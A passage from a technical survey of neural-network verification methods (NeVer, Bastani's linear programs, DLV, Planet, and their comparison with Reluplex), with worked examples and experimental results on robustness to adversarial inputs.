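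The two slowest runs lie on either side of the network's true extreme, where the margin is smallest. Even there, the loop stopped with p above 0.17. This was fortunate, because a smaller p requires much more computation. To measure how much more, Pulina and Tacchella repeated the easy check at ±0.65 m with smaller starting values of p. In the table below, the second and third columns follow from the definition of the boxes, and the rest are their measurements.

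| p | Boxes per unit | Combinations for three units | Variables in HySAT's encoding | Clauses | HySAT time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 s |
| 0.05 | about 180 | about 6 million | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 s |
| 0.005 | about 2,700 | about 20 billion | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

All three runs proved the same property, so the extra precision was unnecessary. It makes sense to start with wide boxes and narrow them only if the proof fails.

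### Repair by retraining

A spurious counterexample is an input on which a slightly less precise network would have broken the rule. Pulina and Tacchella suspected that the real network was also weak on such inputs, and tested this by adding them to the training data.

In the first test, Pulina and Tacchella used the simulator to label the new examples correctly. The first spurious counterexample from the check at ±0.575 m was an input for which the network predicted 0.484 m and the simulator gave 0.17 m. After they retrained the network with this one extra example, NeVer proved a range of ±0.4 m. They also trained ten control networks with one random extra example each, and the tightest ranges they could prove for these were between ±0.47 and ±0.6 m. A second round brought the range down to ±0.355 m, almost the desired value, compared with ±0.4 to ±0.56 m for ten more controls. The evidence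 that spurious counterexamples help more than random examples comes from a single small network, and Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation for it. They also saw cases where adding an example made a previously proved range unprovable.

A simulator is often unavailable, since people tend to use networks where the true function is unknown. The automatic version of repair therefore labels each spurious counterexample with the network's own output. That output lies within the thresholds by definition, so the new example trains the network towards an acceptable value at a point where it was close to failing. NeVer retrains and shrinks p after each counterexample. It proved safety at ±0.45 m this way in three rounds and 3.11 seconds, while ±0.425 m remained unsafe after 13 rounds.

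Shrinking p was an important part of this. When Pulina and Tacchella kept p at 0.5 and relied on retraining alone, reaching the same ±0.45 m took 36 rounds and 59 seconds. By then the added examples amounted to about a quarter of the original data, so the risk of overfitting was high.

The proof always concerns the retrained network, and only its output range, so a network that returned 0 for every input would also pass. The blogger at decomposition.al similarly complained in *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016) that the network in the case study was tiny and that an output range was a rather boring thing to verify.

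### Interval propagation compared with simplex

Like other SMT solvers, HySAT uses a DPLL search, but it handles arithmetic with intervals instead of simplex. It keeps an interval for each variable and uses one constraint at a time to remove impossible values. If x lies in [−1, 3], y lies in [0.6, 0.8] and y = σ(x), then x must lie between 0.405 and 1.386. When no constraint can shrink an interval any further, the solver splits one in two and explores each half. If an interval becomes empty, the solver has found a contradiction and backtracks.

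Thrun's method also passed intervals back and forth, but it calculated them with simplex. For purely linear constraints, simplex is often much better than interval propagation. Suppose x and y lie in [0, 1], and the constraints are y = x and y = x + 0.1. A simplex-based solver gives y − x its own variable, which would have to equal both 0 and 0.1, so it reports a conflict at once. Interval propagation first deduces that y is at least 0.1 and x at most 0.9, so both must lie in [0.1, 0.9]. The second round narrows this to [0.2, 0.8], and the interval becomes empty only in the sixth. With 0.001 in place of 0.1, it would take about 500 rounds.

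In return, interval propagation can handle nonlinear functions directly, as long as the solver has a rule for using them to narrow intervals. Rounding errors are also easier to manage, because the solver can round every bound outwards without losing any solutions.

For a satisfiable formula, simplex finds exact values, whereas an interval solver may stop with a small box that might contain a solution. NeVer takes the midpoint of HySAT's box as the input to test. Even if the box contains a solution, the midpoint may not be one, which is another reason to run the real network before declaring it unsafe.

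### The solver comparisons of 2011 and 2012

Any SMT solver for linear arithmetic can handle NeVer's boxes, even if it doesn't support the exponential function, so networks could serve as a test for all such solvers. Pulina and Tacchella first compared leading solvers on these formulas in 2011 and found the formulas hard for the solvers of the day. A more extensive evaluation (Pulina and Tacchella, 2012) presented neural networks as an outstanding challenge for SMT solvers.

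According to Leofante and colleagues, the later work also added local versions of the properties, which cover only a region of the input domain, and global sensitivity, which concerns how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input. A local query is often easier because a small region confines each unit's input to a few boxes.

The solvers could handle a single hidden layer of about 10 to 20 units. Larger layers were difficult because the number of box combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. At p = 0.5 each unit has ten boxes, so 20 units have 10²⁰ combinations, compared with about a million for 20 ReLU units. A solver can discard many combinations at once, and the weighted sums rule out others, but each refinement adds boxes to every unit and enlarges the search. Leofante and colleagues likewise put the limit of these early methods at tens of units and conclude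 that the encoding hardly scales to deep networks.

### Sigmoid networks since 2012

Leofante and colleagues report that Scheibler and others tried SMT solving with nonlinear arithmetic in 2015 and met essentially the same limits as in 2012. This approach lets the solver handle the sigmoid directly, which might have reduced the search by removing the need for boxes.

*Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct comparison. It encodes the sigmoid in three ways for iSAT, the successor of HySAT. The *compositional* encoding uses operations iSAT already supports, writing y = σ(x) as 1 = y(1 + exp(−x)). The *dedicated* encoding adds a rule to the solver that narrows intervals with σ and its inverse in one step. The third encoding uses boxes of width 0.5, much as NeVer did.

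Each of the 16 test networks takes a train's speed and position and the position of the train ahead, and outputs a recommendation for or against emergency braking. The networks had two to five hidden layers and 24 to 500 hidden units. Grundt and colleagues ran four queries on each network, with a limit of four hours per run.

| Encoding of the sigmoid | Runs finished, of 64 | Total running time |
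|---|---|---|
| Dedicated rule | 36 | 4.87 days |
| Compositional | 32 | 5.74 days |
| Boxes | 26 | 7.14 days |

The boxes were faster on some queries but usually took about ten times as long as the dedicated rule, or longer. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the many "if" statements make the logical search harder, though they had not yet tested this. They dropped the boxes from their later experiments. These results are not quite conclusive for NeVer, because they kept the width of the boxes fixed and did not refine them after a spurious counterexample. But their boxes followed the curve more closely than NeVer's, because each one ended at the sigmoid's true value.

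They then fixed an unrelated weakness in iSAT. The solver turned long sums into unbalanced trees of additions, and its preparation time grew exponentially with the number of terms. Using balanced trees cut much of this time and also sped up the solving.

With the improved solver, they tried to prove a harder property, that the network must advise braking whenever the train travels at more than 20 and at most 80 metres per second and the gap to the train ahead is at most 400 metres, the safety distance. The dedicated rule proved this for six of the 16 networks and the compositional encoding for two. The largest of the six had 200 sigmoid units, roughly ten times the limit in 2012.

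The dedicated rule lost its advantage on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Grundt and colleagues took 20 images and asked, for each of the nine wrong digits, whether changing every pixel by up to 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could make that digit score at least as high as the right one. They did this for two networks, with 588 and 1,176 hidden units, which gave 360 queries. The solver proved 119 of them with the dedicated rule and 118 with the compositional encoding, and nearly all the others timed out. An image is safe only if all nine of its queries succeed, so these figures do not mean that a third of the images were robust. Network size made little difference to the success rate, probably because such small changes already leave each unit with a narrow interval.

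General-purpose solvers were further behind in 2023. Z3 and Yices 2 did not support the sigmoid, but cvc5 and MathSAT did. On networks trained with sensor data from an electric motor, cvc5 finished none of the sigmoid queries within an hour, and MathSAT was reliable only on the two smallest architectures, with 16 and 24 hidden units. All four solvers handled most of the corresponding ReLU queries.

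NeVer's developers later moved away from SMT solvers. Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella's *pyNeVer* describes a successor that passes polytopes (bounded polyhedra) through the layers and uses linear programs to find the bounds of each unit. It supports sigmoid and ReLU units. The user can set the precision separately for each unit, which removes the main inefficiency of NeVer's single p.

Guidotti and colleagues tested this on nine queries about ACAS Xu's ReLU networks, chosen because the coarsest analysis had failed on all of them. Treating every unit exactly proved all nine properties in a total of 1,422 seconds, while treating at most one unit per layer exactly proved seven in 148 seconds. They picked those units by a simple fixed scheme, without using counterexamples. *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, by Demarchi and Guidotti, later returned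 to the guided refinement that had been left out of NeVer.

*NeVer2* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024) presents the current version, which adds a graphical interface so that engineers with no background in verification can design, train and check a network in one program. In most of the paper's tests, the tool was slower than α,β-CROWN, which had won the three previous verification competitions. It was faster than NNV, which uses similar algorithms, and finished some tasks that neither of the others could.

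## Checking the neighbourhood of one input: Bastani's linear programs and DLV (2016–2017)

NeVer's robot arm network had three hidden units, whereas image classifiers have thousands of ReLUs or more. By 2016 researchers knew that a change too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier mislabel an image. They call the altered image an adversarial example. Two systems looked for adversarial examples near a single image, and both made the search manageable by covering only part of the image's neighbourhood.

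### One linear program per image

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) wanted a fairer way to measure robustness. Researchers often generated adversarial examples with an algorithm, added them to the training data, and then tested the new network with the same algorithm. If the algorithm found fewer examples, they called the network more robust, but the network might only have learned to resist that algorithm.

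Their measure is the distance from an image x* to the nearest image with a different label, where distance means the largest change to any single pixel. Computing it exactly requires a search over all combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Bastani and colleagues instead run the network on x*, note the state of each ReLU, and require every ReLU to stay in that state. This keeps only one half of the "or" that describes each ReLU, so all the constraints are linear. (The published formula swaps the outputs for the two states, although one of the reviews of *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* at NIPS, a machine learning conference, had flagged the mistake.)

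The inputs that satisfy these constraints form the *linear region* around x*, where the whole network is a single linear function plus a constant. Finding the nearest adversarial example in this region is a linear program:

minimise t, subject to |x_i − x*_i| ≤ t for every pixel i, the ReLU constraints, and score(ℓ) ≥ score(ℓ′) for every other label ℓ′.

To save time, they solve it for only one target label ℓ, the one with the second-highest score at x*.

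The program has an inequality for every ReLU, but most of them don't affect the answer, so the solver starts without any of them. It solves the smaller program, adds the inequalities that the solution violates, and solves again. Once the solution violates none, it is also the best solution to the full program, since the missing inequalities could only have made the optimum worse. In the worst case, the solver adds every inequality. On a network for handwritten digits, this method cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

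### Frequency, severity and the results

Bastani and colleagues summarise the distances with two statistics. *Adversarial frequency* is the share of images that have an adversarial example within distance ε, and *adversarial severity* is the average distance for those images. They set ε to 20 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255.

Bastani and colleagues compared their method with the optimisation algorithm that Szegedy and colleagues had used when they discovered adversarial examples. They tested both on LeNet, trained on the MNIST digits, and also retrained the network for two rounds on adversarial examples from each algorithm.

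| Version of LeNet | Test accuracy | Frequency found by Szegedy's algorithm | Frequency found by linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on examples from Szegedy's algorithm | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on examples from linear programs | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

The linear programs found more than five times as many vulnerable images in the original network as Szegedy's algorithm did. The second row supports the suspicion about circular testing. After the network was retrained on examples from Szegedy's algorithm, that algorithm found a quarter fewer vulnerable images, but the linear programs found nearly as many as before. A NIPS reviewer raised the same objection to the 5.03% in the last row, because the linear programs both produced the training examples and measured the result. Szegedy's algorithm is a fairer test of that network,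 and it found a real but modest drop, from 1.32% to 1.12%.

A larger network for the CIFAR-10 photographs did much worse. It labelled 91.31% of the test images correctly, but 61.5% of them had an adversarial example within the limit, at an average distance of 2.82. Checking each image took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. One round of retraining lowered the frequency to 59.6% and raised the average distance to 3.88, while accuracy fell to 90.35%.

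Severity is harder to interpret because, as another reviewer noticed, it can appear to get worse when a network improves. Suppose two images have adversarial examples at distances 5 and 15, for an average of 10. If retraining pushes the second beyond 20, that image drops out of the calculation and the average falls to 5, though neither image has become more vulnerable. This may be why the average distance for LeNet fell from 12.4 to 11.7 after retraining on the linear programs' examples, even though fewer images were vulnerable.

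### What the distance proves

A small network shows how far the reported distance can be from the true one. Let

g(x) = ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x),

and suppose the label changes when g(x) reaches 0.9. At x* = 0.1, the first unit is active and the second inactive, so the linear region is x ≥ 0, where g(x) = x. The linear program finds an adversarial example at x = 0.9, a distance of 0.8. This example is real. But g(−0.3) is also 0.9, and −0.3 is only 0.4 away from x*. If the question is whether the label can change within a distance of 0.5, the linear program finds no violation although one exists.

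As Bastani and colleagues state, the reported distance is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and the reported frequency is a lower limit. Searching for only one target label also biases the distance upward and the frequency downward. The finding that the CIFAR-10 network is fragile still holds, because a complete search could not have found fewer vulnerable images. A low frequency, such as LeNet's, is much weaker evidence of robustness.

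The linear program may return fractional pixel values, but MNIST pixels are whole numbers, and rounding can restore the original label. Bastani and colleagues therefore required the wrong label's score to exceed the others by a clear margin when they generated training examples.

In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) survey methods that they describe as sound, and include this one as an incomplete method because it considers only one linear segment. But their teaching code returns "holds" if the nearest adversarial example in that segment is far enough away. For the network above and a distance of 0.5, it would wrongly return "holds".

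### DLV: a finite set of manipulations

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues presented the tool DLV (Deep Learning Verification) in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016, extended version 2017). DLV checks a finite set of points around the image, and it can do this in the hidden layers as well as among the pixels. It doesn't need the ReLUs to stay in fixed states.

A *manipulation* raises or lowers the values of some chosen units by a fixed step. With two units there are eight manipulations, because each unit can go down, stay the same or go up, and at least one must change. DLV applies one manipulation after another until the values leave the region, checking the label at each point. If the label never changes, and the rectangles spanned by the steps cover the region, DLV reports that the network's decision is safe with respect to these manipulations.

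DLV then moves to the next layer. The new region must cover the previous one when mapped back, and the new steps must be fine enough that a sequence of them can reproduce any step in the previous layer. Huang and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, if the network is safe with respect to the manipulations in the deeper layer, it is also safe with respect to those in the layer before it. DLV uses the SMT solver Z3 to find suitable regions and step sizes.

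After changing the values in a hidden layer, DLV also uses Z3 to search for an input image that would produce them. If there is none, DLV discards the changed values. Otherwise, it runs the network on that image to get the label. NeVer's solver, by contrast, had to decide a formula describing the entire network.

### When the guarantee covers the whole region

Without a further assumption, checking individual points does not show that the points between them are safe. Huang and colleagues call a manipulation *minimal* if no finer manipulation along the way leads to a label that differs from the labels at both ends. A step between two inputs labelled "cat" is not minimal if it passes through an input labelled "dog", and DLV could miss that input. They prove that if every manipulation is minimal and the search is exhaustive, a safe verdict holds for every point in the region.

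They concede that computing minimal manipulations is impractical. They justify using discrete steps on the grounds that pixels take only whole values from 0 to 255, so steps of one unit in the input layer would miss nothing. This is true, but there are far too many images to search. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image may change by at most one unit, there are 3^784, or about 10^374, images to check. The argument also doesn't apply directly to hidden layers, where values are not whole numbers.

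The implementation also relaxes the link between layers. When the steps had to reproduce those of the previous layer exactly, they became so small that the checks took too long. DLV therefore lets a sequence of steps end near its target, within a precision that the user sets.

Huang and colleagues' demonstration shows how a coarse grid can fail. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), DLV took steps of 1 in each direction and checked nine points, including the centre. All had the same label, so DLV counted the decision as safe with respect to those manipulations, even though the label changed elsewhere in the square. When DLV moved on to the first hidden layer, it found a change of label, but only because one of the new points happened to fall on the other side of the boundary.

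A Lipschitz constant can close these gaps. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), follow-up work showed that such a constant can guarantee minimality. Zakrzewski's grid method had relied on one about fifteen years before DLV. A classifier's label cannot change between two neighbouring grid points if the correct label's lead at those points is larger than the constant allows it to fall between them.

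### DLV on image networks

Hidden layers in image networks have too many units for DLV to manipulate all of them, so it selects those whose values are furthest from the layer's average. In most of the experiments it also divides the selected units into groups of five, called features, and treats the groups as independent. If 40 units can each go down, stay the same or go up, there are 3^40 (about 10^19) combinations, and splitting the units into eight independent groups reduces this to 8 × 3^5 = 1,944. However, DLV can then miss a label change that depends on a particular combination across groups.

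Huang and colleagues ran the experiments on a laptop and list the settings in an appendix. For all four image networks, the step size was 1 and each selected unit could move one step in either direction.

| Images | Parameters in the network | Units selected | Time to find a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 600,810 | 150 of 21,632 | up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,250,858 | 500 | seconds to 20 minutes |
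| German traffic signs | not reported | 1,000 | seconds to about 20 minutes |
| ImageNet photographs | 138,357,544 | 20,000 of 3,211,264 | not reported |

DLV found many errors. The network classified one altered stop sign as a 30 speed limit and labelled an altered 80 sign "30" with 99% confidence. Safe verdicts were rarer and covered fewer possible changes. On some MNIST images, DLV checked changes to at most 40 units in the first hidden layer, continued through the remaining layers and reported the decision safe. Most small changes to an image would probably affect other units too, so this verdict doesn't cover them. DLV also reported one ImageNet street sign safe for changes to 20,000 units, about 0.6% of the layer, using a single-path search that tries the features in one fixed order.

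DLV was no better at finding adversarial examples than methods without any guarantee. On 500 MNIST images, its single-path search over up to 450 units succeeded for 98%, at an average Euclidean distance of 0.27 from the original. JSMA, which uses the network's derivatives to choose pixels to change, took a similar time and succeeded for 99%, at an average distance of 0.11. DLV can also try many different orders, which may take longer, and on one image this produced a closer adversarial example than JSMA's.

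### The criticism from Reluplex

Reluplex searches over the possible ReLU states, so its designers had reason to object to both shortcuts. Katz and colleagues write that fixing every ReLU makes the problem convex, but that the method can then verify only an approximation of the desired property. Bastani and colleagues had already called their computation approximate, stated the direction of its error, and presented it as a measurement rather than a proof.

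Katz and colleagues also ask what happens when a ReLU's input at x* is exactly zero, on the boundary between the two states. Bastani and colleagues address this case only with a rule that always selects one state. In the network above, both units have input 0 at x* = 0. If the rule makes both active, the constraints are x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, which leave only the point x = 0. Making both inactive also leaves only this point. In either case the linear program has no solution, although the label changes at −0.3. Exact zeros may be rare in practice, but an input close to zero causes a similar problem, because the linear region then ends close to x*.

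The objection to DLV is that a safe verdict depends on the assumption that the finite set of points represents the infinite region. Huang and colleagues include this condition in their theorem, and their two-dimensional example shows what can happen without it. Their abstract limits the guarantee to "the given region and family of manipulations", but they later promise "a guarantee that a misclassification is found if it exists" without repeating the limit. The objection is fair when applied to that later wording and to the experiments, which did not establish that the steps were minimal.

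Huang and colleagues replied in the 2017 version that the benefits of handling continuous spaces were not yet clear, since roughly linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. That may explain why a coarse search so often finds a violation, but it doesn't justify trusting the search when it finds none. Their stronger reply was that Reluplex had handled 300 ReLUs, while their MNIST network had 630,016, and they doubted that a method encoding the full network could scale that far. They also admitted that DLV's verification takes exponential time in the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images.

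### Searching part of a region and enclosing all of it

Bastani and colleagues describe their restriction as "in some sense" the opposite of a relaxation. It removes some of the network's real behaviours and adds no false ones, so every violation it finds is real, but it may miss others. A relaxation gives reliable proofs, but the violations it finds may be spurious.

For g(x) around x* = 0.1, the two approaches give lower and upper bounds on the true distance to a label change, which is 0.4. For changes of up to r, where r is at least 0.1, interval arithmetic bounds the first term by 0.1 + r and the second by 3(r − 0.1). These bounds sum to less than 0.9 when r is below 0.275, so the label cannot change within that distance. The linear program finds a label change at distance 0.8. Closing the gap requires either a tighter relaxation, such as Planet's, or a search over all the ReLU states.

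Liu and colleagues describe DLV as sound only if its manipulations are minimal. To avoid that condition, their own version uses interval arithmetic to enclose all possible outputs, and returns "holds" only if this shows that every output is allowed. It still searches the hidden layers, but only for counterexamples.

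## Planet: a linear relaxation combined with a SAT solver (2017)

A verifier that covers a whole region has to deal with many combinations of ReLU states, and a good relaxation can rule out large groups of them at once. Rüdiger Ehlers built the tool Planet on this idea and described it in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Planet approximates the whole network with a linear program. A SAT solver then chooses states for the units, and each choice replaces part of the approximation with the exact function. The paper appeared in October 2017, about ten weeks after the conference paper on Reluplex.

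Ehlers (2019) explained the reasoning in a summer-school lecture, *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*. A verifier could give the network to a MILP solver, which represents the state of each ReLU by a variable that must be 0 or 1. These integer variables make the problem hard, whereas linear programs are usually fast to solve. Adding linear constraints that already follow from the network can therefore help, because the solver may need fewer splits.

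### The triangle around a ReLU

Let z be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and suppose that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the ReLU is stable and a single linear equation describes it. If l is negative and u is positive, Planet uses three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two hold because a ReLU returns the larger of 0 and z. The third holds because the graph never rises above the straight line through its two ends, (l, 0) and (u, u). For negative z, the ReLU returns 0 and the line is at or above 0. For positive z, the ReLU returns z, and the line exceeds z by −l(u − z)/(u − l), which is never negative.

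Together, the inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the graph of the ReLU, so every convex set that contains the graph must also contain the triangle. The triangle is convex and contains the graph, so it is the smallest such set. Liu and colleagues call this approximation the triangle relaxation.

The third inequality also follows from the MILP encoding, as Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show. That encoding has a variable d, which is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, and requires

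y ≤ u·d and y ≤ z − l(1 − d).

Now let d take any value between 0 and 1. The first limit rises with d and the second falls, so the largest possible y occurs where they are equal, at d = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this into the first limit gives Planet's third inequality.

The triangle is loosest at z = 0, where the ReLU returns 0 but y may be as large as −ul/(u − l). This maximum is 1/2 when l = −1 and u = 1, but only about 0.09 when l = −0.1 and u = 1. Planet's results therefore depend heavily on the bounds l and u.

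### One linear program for the whole network

Planet gets its first bounds from interval arithmetic. It then builds a linear program from the weighted sums, the input ranges and a triangle for each unstable ReLU. Unlike Thrun's linear programs, this one covers all the layers at once, so the values of all the units have to be consistent with the same input.

In the running example, let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1]. The triangles give

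a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ (1 + x)/2

b ≥ 0, b ≥ −x, b ≤ (1 − x)/2.

The property concerns the difference a − b − x. The upper limit on a and the constraint b ≥ 0 make this difference at most (1 − x)/2, and using b ≥ −x instead makes it at most (1 + x)/2. These two limits average 1/2, so the smaller one, and therefore the difference, cannot exceed 1/2. The difference reaches 1/2 at x = 0, a = 1/2 and b = 0. By symmetry, it can also fall to −1/2.

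Interval arithmetic gave [−2, 2] for the same difference, so [−1/2, 1/2] is a large improvement. It still doesn't prove that the difference stays within [−1/4, 1/4]. The point with a = 1/2 is a spurious counterexample, because ReLU(0) is 0.

The linear program can also improve its own bounds. Planet minimises and maximises the value of each unit, builds narrower triangles from the results, and repeats the process. It includes the negated property in these linear programs, so the bounds only need to cover inputs that might violate the property. Ehlers's lecture illustrates this with the network

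y = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂),

where both inputs lie in [0, 1] and the query asks whether y can be at least 2.5.

| Stage | x₁ | Input of first ReLU | Input of second ReLU | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0, 1] | [−1, 3] | [−1, 2] | [0, 5] |
| Linear programs, with y ≥ 2.5 | [0.31, 1] | [−0.05, 3] | [−1, 1.69] | [2.5, 3.585] |
| First ReLU made active, linear programs again | [0.68, 1] | [1.04, 3] | [−1, 1.32] | [2.5, 3.258] |

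In the second row, the first ReLU's input seems to be able to go slightly negative. But the second ReLU can contribute at most about 1.79, so the first must contribute at least 0.71 for the total to reach 2.5. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so Planet can replace the first ReLU's triangle with the exact equation. The second ReLU remains unstable. Ehlers stresses that tightening is only a preprocessing step and normally leaves some ReLUs undecided.

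The running example is simple enough to solve by tightening alone. Suppose the query asks whether the difference can be at least 1/4. The limits above then require x to lie in [−1/2, 1/2]. New triangles for this range halve the largest possible difference to 1/4, which is reached only at x = 0. Both ReLUs return 0 there, so the third round finds a contradiction. Smaller thresholds need more rounds. Each round moves both ends of the range inwards by twice the threshold, so a threshold of 0.01 would take about 50 rounds, and splitting the range at x = 0 would be much quicker.

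### The search over ReLU states

After the preprocessing, Planet searches over the states of the units that are still undecided.

1. The SAT solver picks an undecided unit and assumes a state for it.
2. Planet passes bounds through the network to see whether this choice forces the states of other units. This takes much less computation than solving a linear program.
3. Planet adds exact constraints for the chosen and inferred states. For an active ReLU these are z ≥ 0 and y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z make y equal to z. For an inactive one they are z ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, which make y equal to 0. Planet then solves the linear program.
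4. If the program has no solution, Planet gives the SAT solver a new rule that excludes the conflicting states, and the SAT solver backtracks. If it has a solution but some units are undecided, the search returns to the first step.

Once every unit has a state, the linear program contains no approximation, so any solution is a real counterexample. If the rules exclude every combination of states, the property holds. There are finitely many combinations, so Planet is complete.

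In the running example, if the first ReLU is active, x lies in [0, 1]. The input of the second ReLU, −x, then cannot be positive, so Planet infers that the second ReLU is inactive. Likewise, if the first ReLU is inactive, the second is active. The difference is 0 in both halves, so one linear program per half rules out a difference above 1/4, and the same split rules out a difference below −1/4. Because the linear programs are exact in both halves, the threshold no longer matters.

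Without the inference step, Planet would make the first ReLU active but keep the old triangle for the second. The difference would then be −b, and b could still be as large as 1/2, so the linear program could not exclude a difference below −1/4.

### Learning from an infeasible linear program

When a linear program has no solution, Planet uses *elastic filtering* to look for a small set of conflicting states, much like an explanation in an SMT solver. It allows the constraints that come from the chosen states to be violated, and minimises the total violation. It then enforces every constraint that the solution violates and solves the program again, repeating this until the program becomes infeasible. The enforced constraints then contain a conflict, and Planet can ignore the rest.

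Suppose that in the running example the query requires a difference of at least 1/4, and the SAT solver has made the first ReLU active and the second inactive. The linear program then has no solution. With elastic constraints, the smallest repair lets a exceed x by 1/4, which violates only the first ReLU's constraint a ≤ x. Once that constraint is enforced, the difference is at most −b, and b cannot be negative, so the program is infeasible again. The conflict involves only the first ReLU, so Planet records that this ReLU cannot be active in any violation of the property, whatever the state of the second. In a network with many undecided ReLUs, a rule like this would halve the number of combinations left to search.

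### Max-pooling

Image networks often contain max-pooling units, which return the largest of several inputs. Suppose a unit has inputs x₁ to x_k with lower bounds l₁ to l_k. Planet requires its output y to be at least as large as every input, and adds the upper limit

y ≤ (x₁ − l₁) + … + (x_k − l_k) + max(l₁, …, l_k).

This is valid because the largest input equals its own lower bound plus its distance above that bound. The right side is at least as large, since it is the sum of the same distance, the largest of the lower bounds, and other distances that cannot be negative.

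This limit is the tightest linear one possible when only the lower bounds are known, but upper bounds can improve it. For two inputs in [0, 1], the formula gives y ≤ x₁ + x₂, which allows y = 2 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, although the true maximum there is 1.

In the search, a max-pooling unit has one state for each input that could be the largest, so a unit with four inputs has four states. Choosing a state makes y equal to that input, which removes the approximation. The original Reluplex does not support max-pooling, so Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues had to rewrite these units using ReLUs to compare the two tools. The larger of p and q is ReLU(p − q) + q, and a unit with four inputs needs three such pairwise comparisons.

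### The collision and digit experiments

Ehlers's main test network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Its six inputs are the vehicles' relative position (two numbers), the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and both vehicles' turning rates. It has a layer of 40 units, a max-pooling layer, a layer of 19 units and two outputs. The network classified all 3,000 data points correctly.

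The 500 queries came from binary searches for the largest region around a data point in which the prediction stays the same. Each search tries a larger region if the current one contains no violation (UNSAT) and a smaller one if it does (SAT). Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that some queries therefore use regions very close to the size at which the answer changes. Such queries are a good test of a verifier's numerical accuracy.

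Ehlers compared Planet with the SMT solver Yices and the commercial MILP solver Gurobi on runs of up to an hour. He ran Yices and Gurobi both with and without Planet's linear approximation.

| Rank by speed | Solver | Planet's linear approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gurobi | yes |
| 2 | Planet | yes |
| 3 | Yices | yes |
| 4 | Yices | no |
| 5 | Gurobi | no |

Adding the approximation moved Gurobi from last place to first, which is strong evidence that the relaxation helps. The evidence for Planet's own search is much weaker, because Gurobi outperformed Planet once it had the same constraints. However, Planet solves its linear programs with the free library GLPK, which may be slower than Gurobi, so the comparison may understate how well the search works.

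Ehlers's second case study was a classifier for MNIST digits with about 1,350 nodes. The layer sizes in his paper allow 2^210 combinations of unit states, although he gives the number as 2^162, and either is far too many to check one by one.

Liu, Xing and colleagues later used Planet to check local robustness in *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022), with a limit of ten hours per query. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, Planet solved all 100 queries, in 6 to 21 minutes on average depending on the size of the allowed change. On a CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, it solved only one of 48, even though the allowed changes were at least five times smaller. The two networks have a similar number of ReLUs, but the second is deeper, which probably hurt Planet because loose bounds in one layer make the triangles in the next layer larger. The second network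 also has about four times as many inputs.

### How Planet differs from Reluplex

Planet and Reluplex both split on the state of a ReLU and learn from conflicts. They differ in what they do between splits. Planet approximates all the unstable ReLUs at once and relies on splitting to make the approximation exact. Reluplex leaves the exact ReLU relation out of its linear program, finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, and then repairs the ReLUs whose inputs and outputs don't match. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing that ReLU too often.

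Reluplex's linear constraints include y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u for each ReLU. The upper bound y ≤ u is a horizontal line, so it is looser than the sloping side of Planet's triangle. The running example shows how much this difference matters before either tool splits or repairs anything.

| Constraints on each ReLU | Resulting bounds on f(x) − x |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−2, 2] |
| Reluplex: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u | [−1, 1] |
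| Planet: the triangle | [−1/2, 1/2] |

Tighter constraints help Planet prove properties, but Reluplex has an advantage when a property is false. Reluplex's repairs may produce a real counterexample before most ReLUs have been assigned a state. Planet reports a counterexample only after assigning a state to every ReLU, and it has no heuristic for choosing which ReLU to split next. In tests by Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, Planet found none of the counterexamples in the ACAS Xu queries within two hours.

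In these tests, Planet took about 1.5 milliseconds per subproblem, compared with 300 for Reluplex. But it builds its triangles once, before the search, and does not recalculate them all after a split. Bunel and colleagues tested a method that used the same kind of split and triangle but recalculated every bound for each subproblem. It took over a thousand times as long per subproblem as Planet, yet solved considerably more of the ACAS Xu queries.

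Planet also accepts a wider range of networks than Reluplex. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) lists fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers for Planet, but describes Reluplex as a solver for fully connected networks with ReLUs.

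## Reluplex: simplex extended with rules for ReLU units

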